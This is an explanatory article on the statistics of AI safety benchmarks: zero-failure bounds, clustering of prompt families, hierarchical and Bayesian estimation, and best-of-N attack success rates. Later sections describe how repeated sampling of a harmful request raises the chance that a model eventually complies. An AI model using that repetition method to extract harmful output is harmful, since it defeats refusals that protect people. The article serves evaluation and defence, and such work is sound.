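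Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and looked at each item within each band. Suppose that 8 of 10 OpenAI models in one band pass an item, and 2 of 5 Anthropic models do. The odds of a pass are 4 to 1 for the first group and 2 to 3 for the second, so the odds ratio is 6. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio for each item:

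$$\text{odds ratio}=\left(\sum_k \frac{p_k\,f'_k}{t_k}\right)\Bigg/\left(\sum_k \frac{f_k\,p'_k}{t_k}\right).$$

In band $k$, $p_k$ and $f_k$ are the numbers of OpenAI models that pass and fail the item, $p'_k$ and $f'_k$ are the corresponding numbers for Anthropic models, and $t_k$ is the total. A ratio of 1 means the developer makes no difference. Among 398 items, a few ratios will be far from 1 by luck. The researchers therefore simulated 5,000 sets of results with no developer effect, noted the most extreme ratio in each set, and flagged a real item only if its ratio was more extreme than 95% of those.

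The researchers flagged 13 items when they matched models on one overall ability, but only one when they matched them on ability for the relevant type of request. With a second statistical method, the counts were 17 and two. Matching by harm category left two flagged items, both about cybercrime. The researchers also compared closed models with open ones and flagged no items, although the average pass rates were far apart, at 0.78 and 0.51.

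Aggregating scores across harm categories could make some test items appear to favour one company's models. If one company's models are better at refusing copyright requests, the other's are better at refusing direct ones, and their overall abilities are equal, copyright items will appear to favour the first company. This apparent favouritism disappears when the models compared have equal copyright ability.

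But the disappearance was less complete than the fall from 13 to one suggests. Stewart and colleagues also report a looser cutoff, set separately for each item, that about 20 of the 398 items would exceed by chance. With one overall ability, 94 items exceeded it, and 50 still did after the split into three types. The researchers add that the narrower abilities come from the same items being tested, so matching on them can hide a real difference. If one company's models were better at refusing cybercrime requests, comparing models that are equally good at refusing them would not reveal it.

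The researchers list other limits. The 81 models are a convenience sample, and models from one company share training methods, which may inflate the differences between developers. The judges' biases carry over into the results, and the strict pass mark discards differences of degree. The researchers tested one release of one benchmark and did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's own classifier. They conclude that there is more than one trait but do not claim to know how many. Google funded the work, employs three of the eight authors and competes with both companies they compared.

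### Categories are averages too

The argument that users need the rate for their own kind of request also applies within harm categories. Most of HarmBench's categories mix direct requests with contextual ones. Suppose a third of the prompts in a category are contextual, and a model fails on 30% of those and on none of the direct ones. Its category rate is 10%, which is wrong for both kinds of request. Anthropic's drug results have a similar problem, since many of the failures followed one pattern, in which the model refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details.

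A category rate also depends on how testers chose the prompts. OpenAI built its category tests around conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

An evaluator could split categories further, but every split leaves fewer prompts in each group. Burnell and colleagues warned that findings from small slices of data can be artefacts. They recommended large and varied test sets, corrections for multiple comparisons, and choosing the important features in advance where possible.

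Small samples already limit what developers can conclude from the categories they have. In Anthropic's multi-turn child safety tests, Claude Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 84% of conversations (±6 points) and Claude Fable 5 in 88% (±5 points). These margins of error are too wide to tell whether the newer model is worse. OpenAI likewise found a decline on hateful content in its image tests that was not statistically significant.

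### What zero failures can rule out

The problem is easiest to see when a model has a perfect record in a category. Suppose it has a true failure rate of $p$ and the testers send it $n$ independent prompts. The chance that it passes all of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the true rate were higher than this bound, a perfect record would happen less than one time in 20. Because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, the bound is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large, which gives the rule of thumb used earlier. The bounds for HarmBench's categories, using the item counts in the audit, are as follows.

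| Category | Items | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| General harm | 22 | 12.7% |
| Harassment | 25 | 11.3% |
| Chemical or biological harm | 56 | 5.2% |
| Illegal activities | 63 | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 4.5% |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 4.4% |
| Copyright | 100 | 3.0% |
| All items | 398 | 0.75% |

A model with a perfect record on general harm could still fail on one such request in eight. Each bound has 95% confidence only for its own category. For 95% confidence in all seven bounds at once, a standard correction replaces 0.05 with 0.05/7, which raises the bound for general harm to about 20%. By comparison, a perfect record on all 520 AdvBench prompts gives a bound of about 0.57%.

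Small categories are more useful for finding weaknesses than for showing that a model is safe. If a model fails on 8 of the 22 general harm prompts, the 95% interval for its true failure rate starts at about 17%, which gives a developer good reason to investigate. But even passing all 22 wouldn't establish that the model is safe in that category.

### Which harm rates a benchmark can certify

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, starts from the harm rate instead and calculates how many prompts a perfect record needs before it supports a claim of safety. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security firm. The calculation compares two hypotheses about a category, that the model's harm rate is an elevated $p$ or that it is half as high. A perfect record on $n$ prompts multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

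$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}.$$

At a rate of 1%, 138 prompts reduce this factor to one half. Halving the rate roughly doubles the number of prompts needed.

| Claim after no failures | Prompts needed at 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the elevated rate at least halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with this rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
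| The odds of the elevated rate fall at least tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for all three claims at a rate of 1%, but for none of them at 0.1%. A model with the lower rate would have a 59% chance of passing every prompt. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are informative about common harms but far too small for rare ones, and considers it an overcorrection to call them nearly worthless.

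This conclusion is about whole benchmarks, and the results for single categories are much less encouraging. HarmBench's largest category has 100 prompts, too few for even the weakest claim at 1%. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts per category, enough for all three claims at 1% but for none at 0.1%. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. Kaur estimates that an evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%.

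For very rare harms, no affordable benchmark is large enough. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, finding no failures can't halve the odds that a model has an elevated failure rate when that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good estimates of these rates.

A skilled attack can provide more evidence than a large set of fixed prompts. If an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones, its failure lowers the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, since $(1-0.9)/(1-0.1)=1/9$. If it would succeed against 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence. Finding the two success rates is harder than doing this arithmetic. Kaur suggests measuring the rate for unsafe models on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and accepts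 that the rate for acceptably safe models is harder to estimate.

Kaur wants developers to report each harm category separately, with the exact numbers of prompts and failures. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, only one result came with both numbers.

All these calculations assume that the prompts are approximately independent. Differences in difficulty between prompts do not undermine the upper bound on their average failure rate, because they make a perfect record less likely than the formula implies. But as Kaur points out, any correlation between prompts, such as that among rewordings of one request, makes a perfect record more likely at a given failure rate, so the true bounds for HarmBench's categories could be higher than those in the table.

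## The case for treating each prompt family as one observation

Suppose a tester writes a request for help with credit card fraud and rewords it 24 times. If the model refuses the original, it will probably refuse most of the rewordings too. Those 25 refusals are much weaker evidence about fraud requests in general than refusals of 25 unrelated requests would be. Statisticians therefore hold that testers should calculate uncertainty at the level of the unit they sampled. The tester here sampled base requests, so each prompt family should count as one observation, however many wordings it contains.

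Counting each prompt in a family as a separate observation is an example of what biologists call pseudoreplication, which is treating repeated measurements of one experimental unit as separate units. If a researcher gives a drug to five pregnant mice and measures 50 pups, only five animals received the drug. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, checked a random sample of published experiments in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring. They found that 22% used the right unit, 46% had pseudoreplication, and 32% gave too little information to tell.

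Whether it is a mistake to count each wording of a prompt as a separate observation depends on what the tester wants to learn. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, a reply to Lazic and colleagues, points out that treating repeated measurements of one mouse as independent can produce extra false positives if the researcher wants to learn about more than that mouse. Likewise, 25 wordings of one fraud request are only one observation if the tester wants to learn about fraud requests in general. The tester can count all 25 if the aim is only to measure how often the model fails on those wordings.

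### The design effect

How much evidence a family provides depends on how alike its members are. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the proportion of the total variance that lies between groups:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\text{Var}_{\text{between}}}{\text{Var}_{\text{between}}+\text{Var}_{\text{within}}}.$$

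An ICC of 0 means prompts from the same family are no more alike than prompts from different families, and an ICC of 1 means the model fails on every wording in a family or on none. For values in between, if the average failure rate is $p$ and the model has failed on one wording, the chance that it fails on another wording from the same family is $p+\text{ICC}(1-p)$. With a failure rate of 10% and an ICC of 0.3, that chance is 37%.

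The cost in precision follows from adding up variances. Let each mark have variance $\sigma^2$. The total of $m$ independent marks has variance $m\sigma^2$. If the marks are correlated, each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs in the family adds another $\text{ICC}\times\sigma^2$, so the variance of the total is

$$m\sigma^2\,\big[1+(m-1)\,\text{ICC}\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which Leslie Kish described for surveys in 1965. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would produce an equally precise estimate.

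Suppose a benchmark has 40 families of 25 variants, the ICC is 0.3, and the model fails on 10% of the prompts. The design effect is $1+24\times0.3=8.2$, so the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 122 independent ones. An evaluator who ignored the families would report a 95% confidence interval of 8.1% to 11.9% for the failure rate. Accounting for the families widens it to 4.7% to 15.3%.

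The evaluator can get the same answer more simply by averaging the marks within each family and treating the 40 averages as the data. In this sense, each family is one observation. The effective sample size is 122 rather than 40 because a family's average is more precise than the mark on a single prompt.

With the same ICC and failure rate, the choice of families matters far more than the number of prompts:

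| Design of a 1,000-prompt benchmark | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated prompts | 1 | 1,000 | ±1.9 points |
| 200 families of 5 | 2.2 | 455 | ±2.8 points |
| 40 families of 25 | 8.2 | 122 | ±5.3 points |
| 10 families of 100 | 30.7 | 33 | ±10.3 points |

Adding more variants to the 40 families would barely help. With 100 variants each, the benchmark would have 4,000 prompts worth about 130 independent ones, and no number of variants could raise that above $40/0.3$, or about 133. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured the same effect for language models that rated the same item ten times. On one test set the ICC was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and the instructions, so the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

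Even a small correlation within families greatly reduces the effective sample size if the families are large. Kaur calculates that an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.1 in families of 25 gives a design effect of 3.4, which leaves 29% of the nominal sample. Measured correlations can be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models that cite sources name individual people, collected 2,400 responses at about 20 per prompt. The ICC within prompts was 0.258, so the responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones. If SORRY-Bench's families of 21 had an ICC of 0.3, its 9,240 prompts would be equivalent to 1,320 independent ones. Safety evaluators rarely publish the ICC, and none of the nine developer documents that Kaur reviewed describes the dependence between prompts.

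### Clustered standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the social scientists' standard remedy into the evaluation of language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of questions. If the test's designers drew questions in related groups, or clusters, the standard error needs an extra term:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s)} .$$

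Here $s_{ic}$ is the score on prompt $i$ in family $c$, $\bar s$ is the mean of all $n$ scores, and SE is the ordinary standard error. The sum runs over pairs of prompts from the same family. Suppose a failure scores 1 and the failure rate is 10%. A pair in which both prompts fail adds $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ to the sum, a pair with one failure subtracts 0.09, and a pair with none adds 0.01. If failures are scattered at random, these amounts cancel on average and the ordinary standard error is about right. If failures concentrate in certain families, pairs of failures are more common and the formula gives a larger standard error. The formula works for families of unequal size and doesn't require an estimate of the ICC.

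Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models on three tests of ability.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages of text | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 maths problems, each in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages of text | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The clustered standard error can be more than three times the ordinary one, although on RACE-H the correction made little difference. MGSM's clusters are the most like prompt families, because each consists of one problem in several translations. Squaring MGSM's ratio of clustered to ordinary standard error gives a design effect of about 3.5, which for clusters of ten implies an ICC of about 0.28. This makes 0.3 a plausible figure for the worked example, but the ICC could be quite different for refusing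 requests than for solving maths problems.

Resampling is an alternative to the formula. A program draws whole families at random, with replacement, recalculates the failure rate, and repeats this thousands of times to measure how much the rate varies. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that does this from a table of individual results, which it needs because a published failure rate doesn't show which prompts failed together.

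Clustering is less of a problem when two models respond to the same prompts. A family that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, so subtracting one model's score from the other's removes much of the variation between families. In Miller's example, where the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a third less variance than in an unpaired comparison. *Who Gets Named* likewise warns that applying the design effect for single rates to a comparison of models would correct in the wrong direction. The differences can still be correlated within a family, for instance if one model handles translations worse, and Miller gives a clustered formula for that case.

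### Repeated tries at one prompt

Repeated responses to one prompt are also a cluster. Miller splits the variance of a score into the variance of the questions' true average scores, $\text{Var}(x)$, and the average variance among tries at one question, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$. With $n$ questions and $K$ tries at each, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right).$$

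More tries reduce only the second term. If the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the terms are 1/12 and 1/6. Two tries then cut the total variance by a third and four tries by half, but more tries can never cut it by more than two thirds. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a less favourable case, in which going from one try to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

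Confusing prompts with responses can also make a published result impossible to interpret. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, used 328 prompts with five responses each and found four prompts on which the model produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. With prompts as the unit, the failure rate is 4 in 328 (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But users receive individual responses, and the report doesn't say how many of the 1,640 were harmful. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there could be anywhere from four to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Anthropic noted that about half of the responses to one flagged prompt were bad, which suggests that responses to the same prompt are highly correlated.

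### Fixed prompts or a sample of them

An evaluator can reasonably ignore prompt families when drawing conclusions only about the benchmark. In the terminology of NIST's February 2026 report, AI 800-3, clustering adds uncertainty to generalized accuracy but not to benchmark accuracy.

NIST compared methods of estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, using results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The familiar method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. It gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Running more trials per question narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy, and a generalized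 linear mixed model narrowed them further.

A mixed model combines an average that applies to every question with a random deviation for each one. In its simplest form, for a single language model,

$$\ln\frac{P(Y_{ij}=1)}{1-P(Y_{ij}=1)}=\mu+u_i, \qquad u_i\sim N(0,\tau^2),$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is the result of try $j$ at question $i$, $\mu$ sets the overall level, and $u_i$ is how much easier or harder the question is than average. The left side is the log-odds, which the formula uses because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The spread $\tau$ describes the population of questions, and the fitting procedure estimates it together with $\mu$. For a benchmark of prompt families, the evaluator would add a second deviation that all the prompts in one family share.

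The fitted model also separates inconsistency on one question from differences between questions. NIST compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid, on which a set of models averaged about 83%. The models' results were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but differed more from one table question to another. Repeating a table question would therefore add less information than repeating a logic question, which the average scores don't show.

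### Partial pooling

A rate for each family is useful if testers want to know which requests to investigate. With few wordings per family, raw rates are very noisy. Giving every family the overall average would remove the noise but also the differences. Hierarchical models compromise through partial pooling, which moves each family's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the family has less data. In a simple version, the estimate is

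$$w\,\bar y_f+(1-w)\,\bar y, \qquad w=\frac{m}{m+(1-\text{ICC})/\text{ICC}},$$

where $\bar y_f$ is the family's own failure rate and $\bar y$ is the overall rate. Suppose the overall rate is 10% and the ICC is 0.3. A family that fails on all five of its wordings gets an estimate of 71%, and one with no failures in five gets 3.2%. With 25 wordings and no failures, the estimate falls to 0.9%.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, offer this approach as a general framework for evaluations, with software from the UK AI Security Institute. Their statistical models can have many levels, such as attempts within questions, questions within subject areas, and subject areas within AI models. The framework is Bayesian, so the analyst specifies a prior distribution (which values are plausible before seeing the data) and the software combines it with the results. They argue that this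 works with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where conventional error bars are unreliable. This matters because running a single AI agent task can cost hundreds of dollars.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, with narrow intervals. The plain mean of all the answers is about 78% because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two subjects, so the larger number of reasoning questions did not pull it toward reasoning, but its interval was wide enough to cover both.

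The interval is rightly wide, because generalising from two very different subjects is uncertain. But Luettgau and colleagues also describe the plain mean as an overestimate, which is true only if coding and reasoning should count equally. Part of the change comes from replacing an item average with something close to a category average. That changes the estimand, so this part of the change does not correct an error in the plain mean.

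### When to stop sampling

Testers can also use hierarchical models to decide when to stop collecting data. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software, from the same institute, that updates its estimates as results arrive. It stops repeating a prompt when the estimate for that prompt is precise enough, and stops testing a whole group of prompts when the group's estimate is precise enough. Pilditch ran nine tests of about 200 questions, with ten trials per question, and compared the full results with those the software would have collected before stopping. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

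These tests covered maths, science, general knowledge and writing, and safety failures are often much rarer. If a model has not failed yet, its interval can be narrow long before the testers have enough data. The software therefore treats intervals as five times their actual width when the measured score is below 1%. The lowest score in the nine tests was about 5%, so none of them triggered this rule, though Pilditch validated it separately. The rule applies only to low scores, so an evaluator who scores safe responses as 1 would not trigger it for a model that is safe 99.5% of the time. They would have to score failures as 1 instead.

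Pilditch's method assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the observations within a group would not change their joint distribution. Prompt families break this assumption when a group contains several of them, because two wordings of one request are more alike than two prompts picked at random. Pilditch's general remedy is to define finer groups, which here would mean one for each family. The savings would then be smaller, because each group needs enough data of its own.

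### Too few families

The main practical objection to clustered standard errors is that they are unreliable with few clusters. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller recommend them for a large number of clusters and treat few clusters as a complication. If a benchmark has only one family, the deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the clustered formula gives a standard error of zero even though the evaluator has the least information in this case. With ten families of equal size, the formula understates the variance by 10% on average. The usual multiplier of 1.96 for a 95% interval is also too small, and should be about 2.26.

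SORRY-Bench has 440 families, which is plenty, but only ten in each harm category. Splitting scores by category therefore makes the clustered standard errors less reliable as well as larger. Didenko and colleagues cite a customary minimum of about 50 clusters, and report that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. *Pitfalls when estimating treatment effects using clustered data* notes that standard errors also tend to be too small when clusters vary a lot in size.

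MacKinnon (2025), in a talk to users of the statistics program Stata, argued that nobody can know in general how many clusters are enough, because other features of the data also matter. MacKinnon also concluded that the most commonly used clustered standard errors are the worst choice, that better ones are readily available, and that the best methods can be surprisingly reliable even with few clusters. Having few families is therefore a reason to use a better method rather than to treat the wordings as independent, which would usually make the interval even narrower.

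The choice of clusters can also change the conclusion. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) ranked the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and examined whether the data could resolve each of the nine gaps between adjacent models. Four gaps were unresolved when the analysis treated questions as independent, five when it split each of the 14 subjects in half and used the 28 halves as clusters, and all nine when it used four clusters based on difficulty. The typical ICC for difficulty was only 0.019, but each cluster had about 3,000 questions, which implies a design effect of nearly 60.

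The result for difficulty probably overstates the uncertainty, because nobody drew the four levels at random from a population of levels. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that researchers should define clusters by how they drew the sample, not just because observations are correlated. By this standard, prompt families are clusters if the designers chose some base requests out of many possible ones, but harm categories are not clusters if the conclusion is only about the categories in the benchmark.

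### Dependence on the model's assumptions

Bayesian methods work better with small samples, but only to the extent that their assumptions hold. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with a known true score and counted how often each method's interval contained it. With clustered questions and small samples, conventional intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true score less often than they should have, even when adjusted for clustering. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters produced intervals that contained the true score as often as they should at every sample size.

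That model had an advantage because Bowyer and colleagues generated the clustered data from the formula it assumes. When they tried priors that matched the true scores poorly, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the conventional ones. In Pilditch's simulations, however, when questions differed moderately, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and stresses that the software guarantees that an interval will be narrow, but not that it will contain the true value.

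Priors can also be stronger than they look. In the example with coding and reasoning questions, Luettgau and colleagues describe their priors as mildly informative, but the prior for the spread between subjects had a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, and the two subjects turned out to be about 1.8 apart. The 8,025 answers easily outweighed the prior for each subject, but if there had been only a dozen answers per subject, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates close together. Luettgau and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism by arguing that a stated prior can at least be challenged, and they recommend checking what results it implies before fitting the model.

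A perfect record is the hardest case for all these methods. If the model never fails, every deviation from the mean is zero, so the ordinary and clustered standard errors are both zero. The results also contain no information about the ICC. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate drawn from a common distribution, and warns against putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent prompts. For 1,000 prompts in 40 families with an ICC of 0.3, the choice makes a large difference:

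| Method | 95% upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|
| Treat the 1,000 prompts as independent | 0.3% |
| Beta-binomial model with 40 families | 1.2% |
| Treat the data as 122 independent prompts | 2.4% |

The beta-binomial bound is four times the bound that ignores families. But it depends on an assumed intraclass correlation (ICC), which the evaluator would have to take from other models or other tests.

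### A precise mean and a single prompt

Even a correct interval describes only the average over families. In the worked example, that interval runs from 4.7% to 15.3%. If the families' failure rates follow the beta distribution that Kaur's preferred model assumes, only about one family in six has a rate between 5% and 15%, and more than two in five have a rate below 1%. Testing 4,000 families instead of 40 would narrow the margin of error for the average to about half a percentage point, but failure rates would vary as much between families as before.

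Partial pooling gives better estimates for families that the testers included. A new base request has no results of its own, so the same model can predict its failure rate only from the distribution of rates across families. Under that distribution, about 95% of new requests would have a failure rate between zero and 49%.

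## The case for measuring what users and attackers meet

The fourth view is that evaluators should measure what happens to people who use a deployed system, because a harmful response does harm only once someone receives it. The unit is then a real exchange, conversation or user. These people choose their own requests, often in the middle of a long conversation, and some repeat a request until they get what they want, whereas benchmark designers choose the requests in a test and testers send each one a set number of times.

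Ordinary use and attacks require different measures of risk. Someone with an ordinary question usually sends it once, so the relevant risk is the chance that a single response is unsafe. An attacker can send the same request hundreds of times and needs only one unsafe response, so the relevant risk is the chance of getting at least one. Both depend on the per-prompt failure probability $p_i$, the chance that any one response to prompt $i$ is unsafe. The share of unsafe responses over repeated tries, written $\hat p_i$ earlier, estimates $p_i$.

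### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models respond to the same 100 prompts. Model A fails on every prompt 1% of the time. Model B fails on one prompt every time and never fails on the other 99. Both have an average failure rate of 1%. If testers send each prompt $N$ times, the expected share of the $M$ prompts that fail at least once is the best-of-$N$ rate:

$$B_N=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^N\Big].$$

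| Tries per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1% |

These two models are the extremes, because for a given average failure rate, the best-of-$N$ rate is highest when every prompt has the same failure probability and lowest when a few prompts always fail and the rest never do. An average failure rate of 1% is therefore consistent with any best-of-100 rate from 1% to 63%.

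Which model is safer depends on who is using it. A user who sends one of the 100 prompts at random faces the same risk with either model. An attacker who tries a particular request 100 times would probably succeed against Model A but almost always fail against Model B. A user who sends Model B its one bad prompt gets an unsafe response every time. That prompt is easy to find by trying each prompt once, whereas Model A has no particular prompt to fix.

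### Comparing one try with hundreds

Published comparisons sometimes mix these two kinds of rate. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The study reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 and concluded that the first method was more effective. But the 0.89 came from the best of 392 responses to each prompt, and the 0.31 came from a single response. A prompt that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The first method may still be more effective, but comparing these two rates isn't enough to establish that.

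Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of the model. For each of 100 prompts, they collected 49 responses at each of 49 combinations of the settings that control how varied a model's responses are. The one-shot rate, the average over single responses, stayed near 0.2 at most settings, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings allowed more variety. With more variety, many prompts became less likely to fail on a given try, while others went from practically no chance of failing to a small one.

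Two models can have the same one-shot failure rate but very different best-of-49 rates, meaning the share of prompts that fail at least once in 49 attempts. Suppose 20 of 100 prompts always fail on one model and the rest never do. Both rates are then 20%. If those 20 prompts fail 80% of the time on another model and the other 80 fail 5% of the time, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is about 94%.

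Allowing many tries can also make an attack look more sophisticated than it is. Another study compared 17 attack methods, with about 50 tries each, against a baseline of one response to each unmodified prompt. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 0.31 and the best method's was 0.88. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified prompts 50 tries as well, the rate was 0.83. They used a different judge, so the two higher rates are only roughly comparable. They also point out that many of the study's 160 "harmful" prompts were not really harmful, so 0.83 is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is, but it is still good evidence that repetition alone accounts for much of the attacks' apparent success.

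### How the rate grows with more tries

The chance that a single prompt has not yet failed shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, $N$, but the share of a benchmark's prompts that have not yet failed usually shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of $N$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the spread of failure probabilities across prompts. Prompts with high probabilities fail within the first few tries, leaving those with very low probabilities, which take many tries to fail. This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception. It failed on all 159 HarmBench prompts within the tries allowed, so it had no such group of resistant prompts, and its failure rate rose faster than a power law would predict.

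If the spread of probabilities determines how the rate grows, an evaluator can estimate the spread from a small test and predict the result of a larger one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the probabilities follow a beta distribution. Given the rate after $n$ tries, their prediction for $N$ tries is

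$$B_N\approx 1-(1-B_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means that more prompts have probabilities near zero. Suppose 60% of prompts have failed within 100 tries. With $\alpha=0.4$ the formula predicts 84% within 1,000 tries, and with $\alpha=0.1$ it predicts 68%. In tests, Feng and colleagues predicted rates at 1,000 tries from 100 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The fitted values apply only to one combination of prompts, attack method, model and judge.

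Rankings can also change with the number of tries. Feng and colleagues found that one attack method did worse than another with one try but better with 15. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a similar reversal between models. They sent 313 plainly harmful queries, with no attack added, to five open models. The table compares each model's most predictable response to each query with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

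| Model | Queries with a harmful response, single response | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few tries, Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to fewer queries than Qwen 2.5 7B, but after 1,000 tries per query it did worse.

These long runs also magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marked one safe response in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of queries would receive at least one harmful mark in 10,000 tries, even from a model that never responded harmfully. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms on its responses were rarer than one in 10,000, but a judge's error rate can differ between models. Measuring a best-of-10,000 rate therefore requires a much more accurate judge than measuring a one-shot rate.

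Measuring a one-in-a-million probability by repetition alone would take millions of tries. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling. They draw responses from an altered copy of the model that responds harmfully more often, then multiply each result by the original model's probability of producing that response divided by the copy's. Their estimates matched those from plain repetition and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but the method requires access to the model's weights.

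They applied this method to 25 ordinary rewordings of 309 of the queries and found that rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one query, Phi-4's probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. A user's risk can therefore depend heavily on how they phrase a request.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

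A deployed model may receive billions of queries a day, while a test may contain a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, propose a way to forecast the worst failures in deployment from the smaller set of queries in the test.

They begin by estimating the failure probability $p$ of each test query, which can be informative even if no response in the test was actually harmful. They convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which is higher for riskier queries. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

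$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b .$$

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ queries, they extend the line to the point where $S(\psi)=1/n$ and convert that score back to a probability.

A straight line here means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line gives a failure probability of one in a million for the riskiest of 100 queries and one in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000. The factor is then two thirds, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

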